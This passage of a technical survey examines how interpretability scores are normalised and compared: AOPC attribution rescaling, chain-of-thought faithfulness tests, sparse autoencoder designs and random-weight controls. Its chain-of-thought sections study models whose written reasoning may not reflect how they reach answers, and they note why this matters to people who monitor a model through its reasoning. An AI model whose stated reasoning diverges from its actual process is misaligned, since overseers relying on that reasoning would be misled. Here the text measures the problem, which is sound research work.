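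A narrow beam can miss the true limit when tokens matter only in combination. In the either-or model, removing any single input changes nothing, so a search with a beam of one may start with the third input. It then takes the fourth, because only that step has a visible effect, and ends at an AOPC of 0.40 instead of 0.60. A beam of 5 gave stable limits on the other datasets, but AG-News, a set of news texts, needed a beam of 1,000. Edin and colleagues speculate that interactions are the reason. With a beam of 5 and a model that is tiny by current standards, the search took about a minute on one data-center GPU for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

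### How far the rankings moved

The experiments covered eight attribution methods, five datasets and twelve public text classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT or GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on the score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

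The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, between the rankings before and after rescaling. It is 1 if no pair changes order. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that swapped is $(1-\tau)/2$.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
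| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The order of models changed in nine of the ten comparisons. For sufficiency, more than a quarter of model pairs swapped order on Yelp and SST-2. The lowest rank correlation, 0.25 on AG-News, corresponds to swaps in three eighths of the pairs, but only three of the models were trained on that dataset, so a few swaps change the coefficient a lot.

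In the table from Edin and colleagues, rescaling swapped up to about a tenth of the pairs of attribution methods within a model, although they conclude that it leaves the order unchanged. On SST-2 comprehensiveness, the order of methods changed almost as much as the order of models. The order of methods can change because the limits differ from text to text, so rescaling gives more weight to texts with narrow ranges.

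The result casts doubt on eleven studies that Edin and colleagues found in leading venues, all of which compare AOPC across models. Some claim that a training method makes models easier to explain. The claims may still be right, since nobody has shown that rescaling would overturn any particular one. Large gaps can remain after rescaling. On Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a rescaled comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB.

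*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) also defines a score called normalized AOPC, but it removes dictionary features instead of tokens. It divides each drop in output by the difference between the output with everything present and the output with everything removed. That difference is 1 for both linear models, so their scores would stay at 0.75 and 0.90. This division puts outputs on a common scale but does not adjust for how many inputs a model relies on.

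Rescaling also does not settle which measure to use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity as competing definitions of faithfulness that can give conflicting results for the same explanations.

### Does the written reasoning change the answer?

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The model might have given the same answer without this reasoning, even though it looks like an explanation. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting the chain short and asking for the answer early. With a 175-billion-parameter model, the chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets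 of school science questions.

To compare models of different sizes, they used only the extreme case, with no chain at all:

$$U = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer without chain} = \text{answer with chain}\big]$$

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (2023) treats a high $U$, the share of questions a model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, as a sign of unfaithfulness. On seven of eight tasks, the chain changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On six of those seven, it also changed them more often than it changed the smaller models' answers, so $U$ fell and then rose as model size increased. The paper concludes that only models of a certain capability on a task, and no higher, seem to produce faithful reasoning. It also warns that there was no independent way to know how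 the models reached their answers.

A model's accuracy limits the values this score can take. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly without the chain and a share $b$ correctly with it, the two answers must agree on at least $a + b - 1$ of the questions and at most $1 - |a - b|$. On ARC Easy, the simplest of the science sets, the large model was right 96 percent of the time either way, so $U$ could not fall below 92 percent, whatever role the chain played. On AQuA, where its accuracies were 28 and 43 percent, $U$ could be anywhere from 0 to 85 percent.

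### Small models that always pick the same letter

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the scaling test on three families of open models. The smallest model, the 70-million-parameter Pythia, gave the same answer with and without chain-of-thought reasoning on 98 to 100 percent of questions in seven of the eight tasks. By Lanham and colleagues' measure, its reasoning was about as unfaithful as possible.

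The model was hardly answering the questions at all. In the TruthfulQA data the right answer is always A, and there the model scored 100 percent without a chain. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the choices, it scored 26 percent. They therefore measured how often each model picks the same letter when the choices change places, and divided by it:

$$N = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{letter for } x = \text{letter for shuffled } x\big], \qquad U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

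Both letters compared in $N$ come from the model answering without a chain of thought. Bentham and colleagues report that unfaithfulness dropped markedly for the less capable models and that the V-shaped curve for the Pythia family became much shallower. As the formula stands, this drop can only be relative to more capable models, because $N$ is at most 1 and dividing by it never lowers a score. A model that always picks A stays at about 1. Capable models rise above that because a model that follows the right answer to its new position keeps the same letter only about a quarter of the time.

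A second version of the test shows the drop more directly. Here the model sees the choices in one order without the chain and in another order with it, and the answers count as the same only if their content matches. These are the percentages for ARC Challenge, the harder science set:

| Model | Accuracy with chain | Same answer, original order both times | Same answer, two different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
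| Pythia, 70 million | 24.0 | 99.6 | 23.0 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 28.0 | 35.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 58.4 | 66.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 76.6 | 76.4 | 75.2 |

The smallest model goes from the most unfaithful of the four to nearly tied for the least, at roughly the rate expected from guessing. Bentham and colleagues preferred the ratio as their main measure because the second test changes both the order of the choices and the presence of a chain of thought. In Llama 2, unfaithfulness still rose with model size after the correction, consistent with the other half of Lanham and colleagues' finding.

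Before normalization, unfaithfulness had almost no linear relationship with accuracy across models and tasks ($R^2 = 0.025$). After normalization, accuracy accounted for most of the variation in unfaithfulness ($R^2 = 0.740$, or 0.862 with two different orders). Bentham and colleagues concluded that the rate of changed answers is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, not that accurate models reason unfaithfully.

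Part of that correlation comes from the divisor. Suppose three models always ignore their chains, so that $U = 1$ for each. Without a chain, the first knows none of the answers to a set of four-choice questions, the second knows half and the third knows 90 percent, and each picks A whenever it doesn't know. Their values of $N$ are 1, 0.625 and 0.325, which gives normalized scores of 1, 1.6 and 3.1. The third model's score is about three times the first's because it knows more answers, even though neither uses its chain. The correction therefore makes the score depend on accuracy while removing the bias toward particular letters.

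### Chain-of-thought tests since 2025

Such tests remain common. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) lists interventions that check whether the answer changes, including shuffling the choices, among the most common ways to test a chain of thought. *CASE* (2026) still scores faithfulness by early answering and replacing the chain with filler tokens.

But several papers dispute what a changed answer means. Lanham and colleagues had noticed that the chain almost always states the final answer in its last steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that sensitivity to a corrupted chain may therefore reflect where the answer appears in the text, since the model can copy it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its chain from whether a wrong chain misleads it, and ties the chain's role to task difficulty. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought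 Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) points out that scoring only correctly answered questions changes the quantity being estimated, and derives a condition under which this reverses a ranking.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared different tests on the same chains. They added a hint to each question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. In the three smaller models they tested, at least 80 percent of the chains did not mention the hint, which the usual hint test counts as unfaithful. Yet in many settings more than 20 percent of those chains, and in one 60 percent, passed the filler test: replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer. (The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was unreliable, catching only 31 percent of mentions, but the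 results held on a stricter subset without the hint's words.)

Another test trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checks whether its answer changes. For one Llama model, the answer changed for at least half of the chains. The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without the chain, and Lanham and colleagues' measure scores those cases as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava recommend reporting several measures together.

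### Supervised dictionaries as a ceiling for SAEs

For SAEs, the difficulty is that nobody knows the best score a dictionary could reach. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a ceiling by hand for the task of completing a sentence with the right name in GPT-2. They described each sentence by three attributes: the right name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value $v$ of an attribute they computed a direction from the model's activations $a(p)$ on sentences $p$:

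$$u_v = \mathbb{E}[a(p) \mid \text{attribute} = v] - \mathbb{E}[a(p)]$$

Each direction is the average activation on sentences with a given value, minus the overall average. Together the directions form a dictionary, called supervised because researchers choose which concepts it represents. To change the correct name from John to Mary, researchers subtract the direction for John and add the one for Mary. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as when researchers insert the activation from a sentence that actually contains the other name. More than 80 percent of the supervised edits succeeded.

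Makelov and colleagues could then rescale the success rate of SAE edits, with no edit as the floor and the supervised edit as the ceiling. In their 2024 results, SAE edits could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name, but only by altering more features than the supervised edits did. For the repeated name, the scale was unreliable at most places in the model. The unedited model already gave the expected token most of the time, so the gap between floor and ceiling was often within the margin of error.

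Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) judged SAEs more favorably in the published version. Two newer designs, gated and TopK, were now competitive with the supervised dictionary, even when an edit could remove only one feature and add one. The scale did not cause this change. According to the follow-up post *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, the first paper had not tuned its SAEs much for performance, and the abstract of *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* gives the same reason. The better result also came from SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, and standard SAEs trained on ordinary web text did much worse.

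A supervised dictionary is only an approximate ceiling. An SAE could exceed it, and a better choice of attributes would raise it and lower every SAE's percentage. Like any shared scale, it cannot reorder SAEs that make the same edit at the same place. It shows roughly how much room for improvement is left, but building it requires working out by hand which attributes the task depends on.

### When to divide by the attainable range

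Rescaling is right when the score is meant to measure how well an explanation describes a model and the range of possible scores depends only on the model. Both conditions hold for the two linear models, whose attributions are both perfect. Without rescaling, the method would score lower on Model 1 because of a property of that model.

The rescaled score hides a real difference in how much each model relies on a few inputs. The top-ranked input produces 70 percent of Model 2's output but only 40 percent of Model 1's. This makes Model 2 easier to explain briefly, and a study of training methods that aim at such models should not use a score that removes that advantage. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few inputs may be desirable but would measure it separately, by the entropy of the attributions, which is 1.85 bits for Model 1 and 1.16 bits for Model 2.

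The chain-of-thought score is harder to repair because its range depends on what the model can do without its chain, which is close to what the test is meant to measure. Someone who monitors a model by reading its chain has good reason to care that the model could reach the same answers without it. Rescaling ARC Easy to the 8 points between 92 and 100 percent would remove that information and turn a one-point difference into an eighth of the scale.

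Narrow ranges also make rescaled scores unstable, as they did for circuits. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer* drops examples with a range below 0.1 for this reason, which keeps the average stable but changes which examples it describes. It is safer to report the raw score with its limits, such as 0.75 in a range of 0.50 to 0.75 for Model 1 and 0.90 in a range of 0.35 to 0.90 for Model 2. Readers can then see that both models' attributions get the highest possible score and that one model relies on fewer inputs.

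## Dead features, dictionary size and sparsity: comparing autoencoder designs, 2024 to 2026

Rescaling loss recovered can't change the ranking of two SAEs at the same place in a model. But the SAEs can differ in L0, dictionary size and how many features are dead, all of which affect their scores. Anyone comparing SAE designs has to decide which of these to hold equal, and that decision has sometimes determined the result.

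### The designs and the usual curve

The main SAE designs differ mostly in how they choose the active features. The original ReLU design relies on a penalty, which also weakens the features that stay active, because Shi and colleagues note that training can lower the penalty by accepting more reconstruction error. Later designs change this step or the training loss:

- A gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to decide whether a feature is active and another to decide how strongly.
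- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on every token.
- BatchTopK keeps the $b \times k$ largest across a batch of $b$ tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.
- JumpReLU leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.
- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries. A small set of features has to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger set that includes the small one, and so on.

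Researchers usually compare designs by training each at several sparsity levels and plotting reconstruction against L0. A design counts as better if it reconstructs better at the same L0. On SAEs with about 65,000 features, Karvonen and colleagues found a clear order below an L0 of 100, with BatchTopK first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (which changes the form of the penalty during training) and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five were nearly equal, while p-annealing and ReLU were still worse.

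### Equal L0 or equal loss

The choice of what to hold equal mattered more in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). An ordinary SAE is trained to reproduce the activations at its own layer. Braun and colleagues instead inserted the reconstruction into GPT-2 and trained the SAE to preserve the model's next-token probabilities. They call this end-to-end training. A second version, end-to-end plus downstream, also penalizes changes to the activations at later layers, so that the model computes its output in roughly the usual way.

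All the dictionaries had 46,080 features. These are the SAEs they compared at layer 6:

| SAE | L0 | Increase in loss | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, matched on loss | 69.4 | 0.144 | 26,000 |
| Ordinary, matched on L0 | 42.8 | 0.228 | 21,000 |
| End-to-end, matched on loss | 27.5 | 0.145 | 22,000 |
| End-to-end, matched on L0 | 39.7 | 0.099 | 25,000 |
| End-to-end plus downstream, used for both | 36.8 | 0.124 | 15,000 |

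Both end-to-end versions beat the ordinary SAE on the usual curve, whichever quantity is held equal. The autointerpretability scores are less clear. The next table shows the downstream version's score minus the ordinary SAE's, with 95 percent confidence intervals, based on about 200 features per dictionary.

| Layer | Matched on L0 | Matched on loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
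| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

Matching on loss opens a gap at two of the three layers, but this isn't a reversal, because −0.01 is indistinguishable from zero. At layer 6 the downstream SAE is the same in both comparisons, so the gap comes entirely from replacing an ordinary SAE that has 43 active features per token with one that has 69. This suggests that end-to-end training helps interpretability by allowing a sparser SAE at the same loss, and that it doesn't make features easier to explain at the same sparsity. Matching on loss is still reasonable for someone who can tolerate only so much damage to the model's predictions.

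At layers 2 and 6, the choice of matching metric reverses which SAE has more live features. When matched on loss, the plain end-to-end SAE has fewer than the ordinary one at layer 2 (22,000 versus 41,000) and layer 6 (22,000 versus 26,000). When matched on L0, it has more at both layers (20,000 versus 18,000 and 25,000 versus 21,000). At layer 10 it has fewer either way, and the downstream version has fewer than the ordinary SAE in every comparison.

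It is also debatable whether having fewer live features is better. Braun and colleagues prefer fewer, because a shorter list then explains the model's performance over a whole dataset. But researchers who treat dictionary size as a limited resource regard dead features as waste, and two thirds of the downstream SAE's dictionary at layer 6 was dead. The number of live features also depends partly on training settings, since a higher learning rate reduced it with little harm to the curve.

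The ordinary SAE is best at reproducing the activations themselves, but part of its advantage comes only from the length of its outputs. At layer 6, its outputs averaged 92 percent of the original length on tokens after the first, compared with 31 percent for the end-to-end SAE and 56 percent for the downstream version. GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer uses them, so it can still work with short ones. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs did much better, but the overall pattern remained.

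### Dead features and the zero threshold

Dead features raise a similar problem in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024). The paper proves that the standard SAE encoder can't always find the right sparse activations even when they can be recovered, so it tests two alternatives on GPT-2. One adds a hidden layer to the encoder, making it a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The other is sparse coding, which has no trained encoder and searches for each token's activations in 100 small steps. All three dictionaries have 16,896 features.

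| | SAE | MLP encoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Dead features | 11% | 22% | None, strictly |
| Median F1 of explanations | About 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.6 |

The F1 scores come from 500 random features per method. GPT-4o wrote each explanation from a feature's strongest activations, so the sample presumably included only live features. Counting dead features as zero would affect 22 percent of the MLP encoder's features and 11 percent of the SAE's. If the medians are treated as averages, multiplying each F1 score by the share of live features gives 0.78 × 0.83 = 0.65 for the MLP encoder and 0.89 × 0.6 = 0.53 for the SAE. The gap shrinks from 0.23 to about 0.11, but the MLP encoder still scores higher. With the SAE's share unchanged, the two would tie if about 36 percent of the MLP encoder's features were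 dead.

The second language model judged at least five firing and five non-firing examples per feature. If the numbers were equal, answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the SAE's median. The MLP encoder beat the SAE on both sparsity and accuracy, so its lead doesn't come from trading one for the other. O'Neill and colleagues say the lead still needs an explanation and that they had not tuned sparse coding for experiments of this size.

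None of sparse coding's activations was exactly zero, so its L0 was initially 16,896, the highest possible. When O'Neill and colleagues treated values below 0.00001 as zero, it fell to 18.6, the lowest of the three methods. Sparse coding was also reported to have no dead features, but that count did not use the cut-off, so a feature whose activations never exceeded it still counted as live.

When researchers score only live features, as Karvonen and colleagues do with 1,000 per SAE, a design's average score can rise if its hard-to-explain features die. The number that die depends heavily on the training recipe. O'Neill and colleagues reset dead features every 15,000 steps, while Braun and colleagues did not reset them at all. Researchers often train TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with an extra loss that makes dead features reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. Shares of dead features from different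 papers are therefore weak evidence about the designs unless the recipes match.

### Counting bits

Description length offers a way to combine L0 and dictionary size in one number. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active feature, the sender has to name the feature and give its activation. With $k$ active features out of $N$, and $B$ bits for each activation, the cost per token is at most about

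$$\mathrm{DL} = k\,(B + \log_2 N)$$

Here $k$ is the L0. Naming one feature out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. The order of the names doesn't matter, so a more efficient code could name all $k$ together in $\log_2 \binom{N}{k}$ bits. For a public GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000, this code needs about 647 bits to name the features instead of 950. The activations take another 455 bits, at 7 bits each.

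Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the simple bound for this SAE, 1,405 bits per token, with two extremes. One is sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, which takes 5,376 bits. The other is a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. They report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they get that figure by multiplying the 7 bits by the 1,999 bits needed to name an entry. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives 2,006 and moves the dictionary from last place to second. The SAE has the shortest description either way, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

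Description length can reverse a ranking by L0 when dictionary sizes differ. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct equally well, one with an L0 of 50 and 16,384 features and the other with an L0 of 48 and 65,536 features. If each activation takes 7 bits, each active feature takes 21 bits in the first SAE and 23 in the second, because the larger dictionary needs 16 bits rather than 14 to identify a feature. The second SAE is sparser but uses 48 × 23 = 1,104 bits per token, against 50 × 21 = 1,050 for the first. At this size, a dictionary four times larger has to lower L0 by about 9 percent to match the smaller one's description length.

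Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs that were trained on handwritten digits and had the same reconstruction error. The sparsest, which a comparison by L0 would favor, had large dictionaries whose features looked like whole digits memorized from the dataset. The densest had features that were small fragments. Description length was lowest for SAEs between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

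The same reasoning shows when splitting features is worthwhile. Suppose properties A and B each occur on 10 percent of tokens, and a dictionary can have either one feature for each property or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-feature version always has a lower L0, because no token needs two features. But if A and B are independent, the three yes-or-no signals take 0.954 bits per token and the original two take 0.938, so splitting reduces L0 but lengthens the description. If the properties occur together on 8 percent of tokens, splitting reduces L0 and also shortens the description from 0.938 to 0.685 bits per token.

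Description length does little to settle the argument about dead features. With an ideal code, a feature that never fires adds no bits to the encoded activations. Under the simple bound, removing the 22 percent of the MLP encoder's features that are dead would save about a third of a bit per active feature. Dead features would also add bits if the dictionary itself were counted, but Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out because its size becomes negligible over a large dataset.

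### SAEBench and the Matryoshka design

SAEBench avoids choosing one quantity to optimize. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs in seven designs on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. Besides loss recovered and autointerpretability, the benchmark has six measures:

- Sparse probing checks whether a single feature can detect a known concept, such as a profession.
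- Absorption measures how often a general feature goes silent because a more specific one has taken over its work.
- RAVEL tests whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people speak there.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender, and tests whether deleting a few features removes the unwanted one.
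- Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the features for one class harms the detection of that class alone.
- Unlearning tests whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge without harming other knowledge.

Absorption is a side effect of rewarding low L0. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate features for pigs and mammals needs both on the word "pig". It can save one by having the mammal feature ignore pigs, which makes the mammal feature misleading to anyone who relies on it. The benchmark's absorption score for a token is

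$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

where $M$ is how much the main features contribute to the concept's direction and $A$ is how much other features contribute in their place. The published charts show one minus the average, so that higher is better.

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at a given L0. But in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, they rank first on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The order reverses because these measures test different things from reconstruction, not because of rescaling. Similarly, gated SAEs beat p-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but trail them on absorption.

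Matryoshka's lead over the other designs grows with dictionary size. Larger dictionaries generally improve loss recovered and autointerpretability for every design, but they also worsen absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka. As dictionaries grow, spurious correlation removal declines for most designs but generally improves for Matryoshka. So for most designs, whether a larger dictionary is better depends on the measure.

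The test for spurious correlations usually deletes 20 features, which is 0.5 percent of the smallest dictionary but only 0.03 percent of the largest. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether this explained the decline by deleting sets of 5 to 500 features, but the decline remained. They suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept among too many features. They trained all sizes on the same amount of text, so the larger dictionaries also used more compute.

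Two results limit the case for Matryoshka. Its lead often disappears above an L0 of 200, and on Pythia-160M it has no advantage at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the latter to the small model representing concepts such as professions poorly. That is plausible, but the clearest advantage has then been shown on only one model. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight measures into a single score, because the weights would be arbitrary and could hide the trade-offs.

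### When the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

SAEBench tests SAEs at many values of L0 without assuming that any of them is correct. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that a model's activations have a true L0, the average number of concepts present, and that when SAEs are trained with a lower L0, those with incorrect features can score better on the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity.

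In an invented example, two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1. They occur together on 80 percent of inputs, and each occurs alone on 10 percent. The correct dictionary has one feature for each concept. The wrong one replaces the second concept's feature with one halfway between the two directions.

| Features allowed per input | Average error, correct dictionary | Average error, wrong dictionary |
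|---|---|---|
| One | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Two | 0 | 0.05 |

If only one feature can be active, the correct dictionary misses one concept whenever both occur, while the wrong dictionary's blended feature captures both. If two can be active, the correct dictionary makes no errors, but the wrong one still can't represent the second concept alone. The ranking of the two dictionaries therefore reverses when L0, the number of active features, reaches the level the data require.

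Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same in a larger simulation with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. They built the correct dictionary by hand and limited it to an L0 of 5, which gave an error of 4.88. An SAE trained at that L0 had an error of 2.73, but its features mixed correlated concepts. In another simulation, they started training from the correct dictionary with an L0 of 1.8, when the true value was 2, and training moved the features away from the correct directions. Features for concepts that tended to occur with a common concept gained a positive component of its direction, and features for concepts that tended not to occur with it gained a negative component.

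Reconstruction can also be misleading when an SAE is too dense. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes other simulations in which SAEs with about ten times too many active features achieved almost perfect reconstruction. The typical learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true one, well below the 0.95 that counted as recovery.

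Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it. If each feature represents one concept, most feature directions should be nearly perpendicular to any given activation. They project $b$ activations onto all the directions, sort the results from largest to smallest, and take the value at position $n \times b$, for an $n$ well above any plausible L0. In the larger simulation, this value was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it began to rise sharply below an L0 of about 200, which was also where sparse probing worked best. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

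This is higher than the 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend, but their range is a compromise between several measures, including autointerpretability, which is often better at a lower L0. A single true L0 may not exist. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some features and too low for others. This may be why JumpReLU, which can adjust the threshold for each feature, did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at high L0 but performed similarly at low L0.

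The argument shows that a wrong dictionary can score better than the right one on the usual curve. We would need to know the right features to tell whether the curve has misranked any two real designs.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

Without known features, researchers can at least check whether an SAE finds the same ones twice. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, train the same design with different random seeds and pair the features of the two dictionaries one to one, so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. The score is the average similarity of the pairs:

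$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\left|\cos(a_i, b_j)\right|$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature directions from the two dictionaries, $M$ is a pairing between them, and $n$ is the number of pairs. Of seven designs trained on Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK had the highest average similarity, about 0.80 for TopK. Earlier work had reported that two runs might share as few as 30 percent of their features, but that figure is the fraction of features that match, so it isn't directly comparable with an average similarity.

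The average gives every feature the same weight, and the rare ones are much less consistent. These are the results for TopK:

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

The ReLU design has more features in the lowest range, which pull down its average. Leaving out rare features or weighting by firings would therefore probably narrow TopK's lead, though Song and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They also chose the settings that gave each design its highest consistency, so the designs were not matched on L0. Their comparison shows how consistent each design can be, but not which is most consistent at a given sparsity.

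The number of features counted also affects the score in their simulations. With 160 features for 80 true concepts, the learned dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true one but only 0.77 to each other. Song and colleagues explain that a dictionary with spare features has several good matches for each concept, so different runs end up with different ones. Another likely reason is that the comparison with the true dictionary counts only the 80 best-matched features, while the comparison between runs counts all 160.

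Comparing methods by how consistently they learn the same features can also reverse the result of the usual curve. Braun and colleagues found that plain end-to-end SAEs beat ordinary SAEs at equal L0 but learned quite different features from different seeds. Ordinary SAEs and the downstream version were both much more stable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to one trained on 500 million in reconstruction and several other tests, but finding the same features reliably took more data.

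*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gets more consistent dictionaries by replacing the encoder with a separate search for each input's activations, as in sparse coding. Its dictionary consistency is 17.6 percent higher than the average of six SAE designs. Designs differ widely in consistency, so the margin over the best of the six must be smaller.

### Larger dictionaries and rarer features

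A larger dictionary may also find features that a smaller one has no room for. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features. They prove that, under certain conditions and with a suitable L0, increasingly large dictionaries recover these features roughly in order of how common they are. A larger dictionary would then keep the common features found by a smaller one and add rarer ones.

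Peng and colleagues tested the common view that features keep splitting as dictionaries grow, using two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis.

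Peng and colleagues also tracked general and specific features in three hierarchies, including geography and species. At every level, recovery was best with 65,536 or 131,072 features. Some general features became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned at a larger size. A comparison between a small and a large dictionary can therefore reverse depending on the size of the larger one. SAEBench compared designs only up to about 65,000 features, so the worsening absorption it found might also improve in larger dictionaries. But Peng and colleagues studied representations of whole texts, and nobody has shown the same recovery in SAEBench's models.

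## Trained features against random controls, 2025 and 2026

A larger dictionary can also score better by chance, because it offers more features that might happen to match a given concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE features to labels that people had given to images. Even an SAE with random weights matched the labels better as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. They therefore subtract the random SAE's score from the trained one's, which leaves the excess over a random control:

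$$\text{excess} = S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{random}}$$

Earlier work used randomized networks as controls for attribution maps and control tasks for probes. An autointerpretability score of 0.87 looks impressive if the control scores 0.50 but means little if the control scores 0.86. Subtracting the control's score can also reverse a ranking, as selectivity did for ELMo's two layers. However, subtraction adds noise because comparing two methods then involves four scores instead of two. If all scores have independent random errors of the same size, the error in the comparison is about 1.4 times as large.

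*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, treats the comparison as a hypothesis test. Researchers run the method on null models, which keep the network's architecture but lack the mechanism the method is supposed to explain. They count how often a null model scores as well as the real one. If none of $B$ null models does, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching the usual 5 percent level requires at least 19 null models. Training SAEs on that many random models takes a lot of compute, and the main studies used only a few.

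### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomized versions of these models:

- One version had entirely new weights. Heap and colleagues drew them from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix they replaced.
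- Another had new weights everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the model's input, and the matching weights at its output.
- The last used Pythia's published weights from before the first training step.

They also fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so a repeated word got a different vector each time. This version served as a negative control because explanations should fail on it.

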